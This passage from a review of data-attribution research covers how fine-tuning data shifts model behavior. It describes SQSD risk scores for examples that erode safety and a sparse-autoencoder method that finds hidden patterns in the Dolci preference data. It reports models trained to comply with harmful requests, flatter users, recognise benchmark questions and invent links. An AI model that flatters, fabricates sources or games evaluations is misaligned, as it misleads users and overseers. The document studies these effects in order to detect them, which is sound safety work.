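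For each training example $z$, they calculate the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step would make to each adapted weight matrix $m$. The risk score is

$$\mathrm{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m\left\langle\frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert\Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\;\hat V_{{\rm danger},m}-\hat V_{{\rm safety},m}\right\rangle$$

where $\hat V$ marks a direction scaled to length 1. A high score means that the step moves the weights more towards the harmful version than towards the safe one. Dividing by the size of the step matters a great deal, because short answers otherwise get high scores whether or not they are risky.

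To test the scores, they ranked ordinary instructions from Dolly and Alpaca, formed five groups of 1,000 examples ranging from highest to lowest risk, and trained a separate model on each group. They compared the scores with several other methods, including a reward model that reads each example and rates its safety. The table gives harmful compliance rates after training on Dolly.

| Model and ranking method | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
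|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SQSD | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward model | 60% | 15% | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQSD | 80% | 57% | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 68% | 43% | 19% | 38% | 20% |

This is strong evidence that a model's response to ordinary examples contains information about their risk. In 10 of 12 tests, the damage fell steadily from the group ranked riskiest to the group ranked safest. In contrast, He and colleagues' activation method ranked the Dolly examples badly for Qwen. Harmful compliance was 10% after training on the group it ranked riskiest and 26% after training on the group it ranked safest.

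The reward model came fairly close to SQSD in separating the riskiest groups from the safest. Across all the tests, the average gap between them was 49.9 points for SQSD and 43.8 for the reward model. Wang and colleagues built two danger directions from different collections of harmful data, and SQSD's average gap with the weaker one was only about 44.5 points. SQSD's main advantage is that it also orders the groups in the middle, which the reward model did correctly in only one of six tests.

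Besides the two extra versions of the model, the method needs a starting point where safety is sensitive to small changes in the weights. The researchers choose it partly from saved checkpoints of a fine-tuning run. With a less sensitive starting point, harmful compliance after training on the group scored as riskiest was 38% instead of 71%, so the score had missed many of the worst examples.

A developer can reuse the directions for other datasets, and the scores may carry over to other models. Scores calculated with Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for Qwen3-32B, with compliance with harmful requests falling from 28.9% to 2.0%. The ranking was also correct for Llama-3.1-8B, but the model trained on the group rated safest still complied with 28.0% of harmful requests.

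Adding up the scores wouldn't predict how unsafe the final model will be. When Wang and colleagues followed Qwen3-8B through training, its weights first moved far in the danger direction with only a moderate loss of safety, then moved more slowly while safety collapsed. The same example may therefore do little damage early in training and much more near the end.

### Describing a dataset without naming a behavior

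All of these methods require choosing the behavior, trait or value in advance. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for preference data with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network OpenAI used to find persona features. It runs the preferred and rejected answers through the model, records which features are active in each, and groups related features. It also clusters the answer pairs by content.

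For pair $i$ and feature group $m$, let $u_{i,m}$ be positive if the features appear more in the preferred answer and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. If a cluster $C$ contains $n_C$ of the $N$ pairs, its score for the feature group is the average inside the cluster minus the average outside it:

$$\frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{i\in C}u_{i,m}\;-\;\frac{1}{N-n_C}\sum_{i\notin C}u_{i,m}$$

Subtracting the average outside the cluster removes differences found across the whole dataset, such as those that arise because preferred answers tend to be longer. A large value suggests that training will make the model show those features more on this kind of content. A language model then describes each group, and a person reviews the strongest results.

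They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained on Dolci, the public dataset used for Olmo 3. The predicted changes in features closely matched the actual ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). A second version, which looks for changes on particular kinds of prompt, reached 0.58. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci itself, so they measure how well the method predicts behavior on the training domain, not how well it predicts side effects on unrelated questions, which is a harder test.

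The method did pass one such test. It indicated that Dolci would weaken refusals, and on separate benchmarks, models from 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests after preference training. Sun and colleagues found the same loss of safety in Olmo. The cause was visible in the text, since in some of Dolci's pairs the preferred answer complies with an unsafe request. A careful reader would have objected to these pairs but would first have had to find them in a large dataset, and the method helped with that search.

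The second version found stranger patterns in Dolci, which rewarded flattering responses to speculative physics, fan fiction on questionable subjects, recognizing which benchmark a question came from, and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. All four behaviors increased after training, and nearly all the links were invented. Some of the clusters the method identifies make up only about 0.1% of the data, so a reviewer reading a random sample of 100 pairs would probably not see any examples.

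The researchers could not always prevent a behavior they knew about. Their best interventions reduced all four behaviors on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links. When they removed the matching fan-fiction examples, training still tended to increase the behavior, perhaps because related examples remained. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with refusals. Adding a refusal term to the training objective made models refuse more harmful requests, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones.

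This approach probably would not reveal subliminal learning. A sparse autoencoder might show that one set of number lists has unusual numerical features, but those features would not necessarily point to owls. The approach seems best suited to patterns that a person could recognize once shown where to look.

### Requirements and cost

The methods differ most in how much a developer has to know before using them.

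| Method | What the developer must supply | Main cost | Tested on realistic mixed data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the data's average | Test questions for the suspected behavior | 10–27% of the GPU time of a trial fine-tune | No |
| Persona vectors | A named trait, and other datasets for comparison | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples | Partly, including one real dataset |
| Similarity between values | The value the data teaches and the value at risk | Running the model on sample answers | No, each dataset taught one value |
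| Value directions applied to training data | A list of values to compare | Running the model on as little as 1% of the data | Yes, Olmo's training data |
| SQSD | Safe and harmful versions of the model | Extra training once, then a gradient for each example | Ordinary instructions, but not mixed sources |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Preference pairs, but no named behavior | Training the autoencoder once, then running the model on the data | Yes, Dolci |

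The alternative to all of these methods is a trial fine-tune, which shows the real effect. On the small datasets in the Data2Behavior tests, training Qwen3-14B took 28 to 42 minutes on one GPU, compared with about 8 minutes for the prediction. Given how far off the Reagan and New York predictions were, most developers would do better to spend the extra half hour. Predictions make more sense when there are hundreds of candidate datasets, or when a developer wants to know which of a million examples to remove.

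Before running a trial fine-tune, the tester still has to decide which behaviors to look for. A tester who trains a model on the panda data and never asks it about animals will miss any change in what it says about pandas. The sparse autoencoder method is most useful at this point because it can suggest behaviors to test for, and a trial run can then show whether they appear.

Any method that averages over examples may also fail on mixed data. Adding modern bird names to obsolete ones moves the dataset's average away from the obsolete names, so such a method should predict a weaker 19th-century persona. Clarke and colleagues instead found that the persona became stronger for one user's name. Neither an average nor a sum of scores for single examples can represent the connection between the user's name and the persona.
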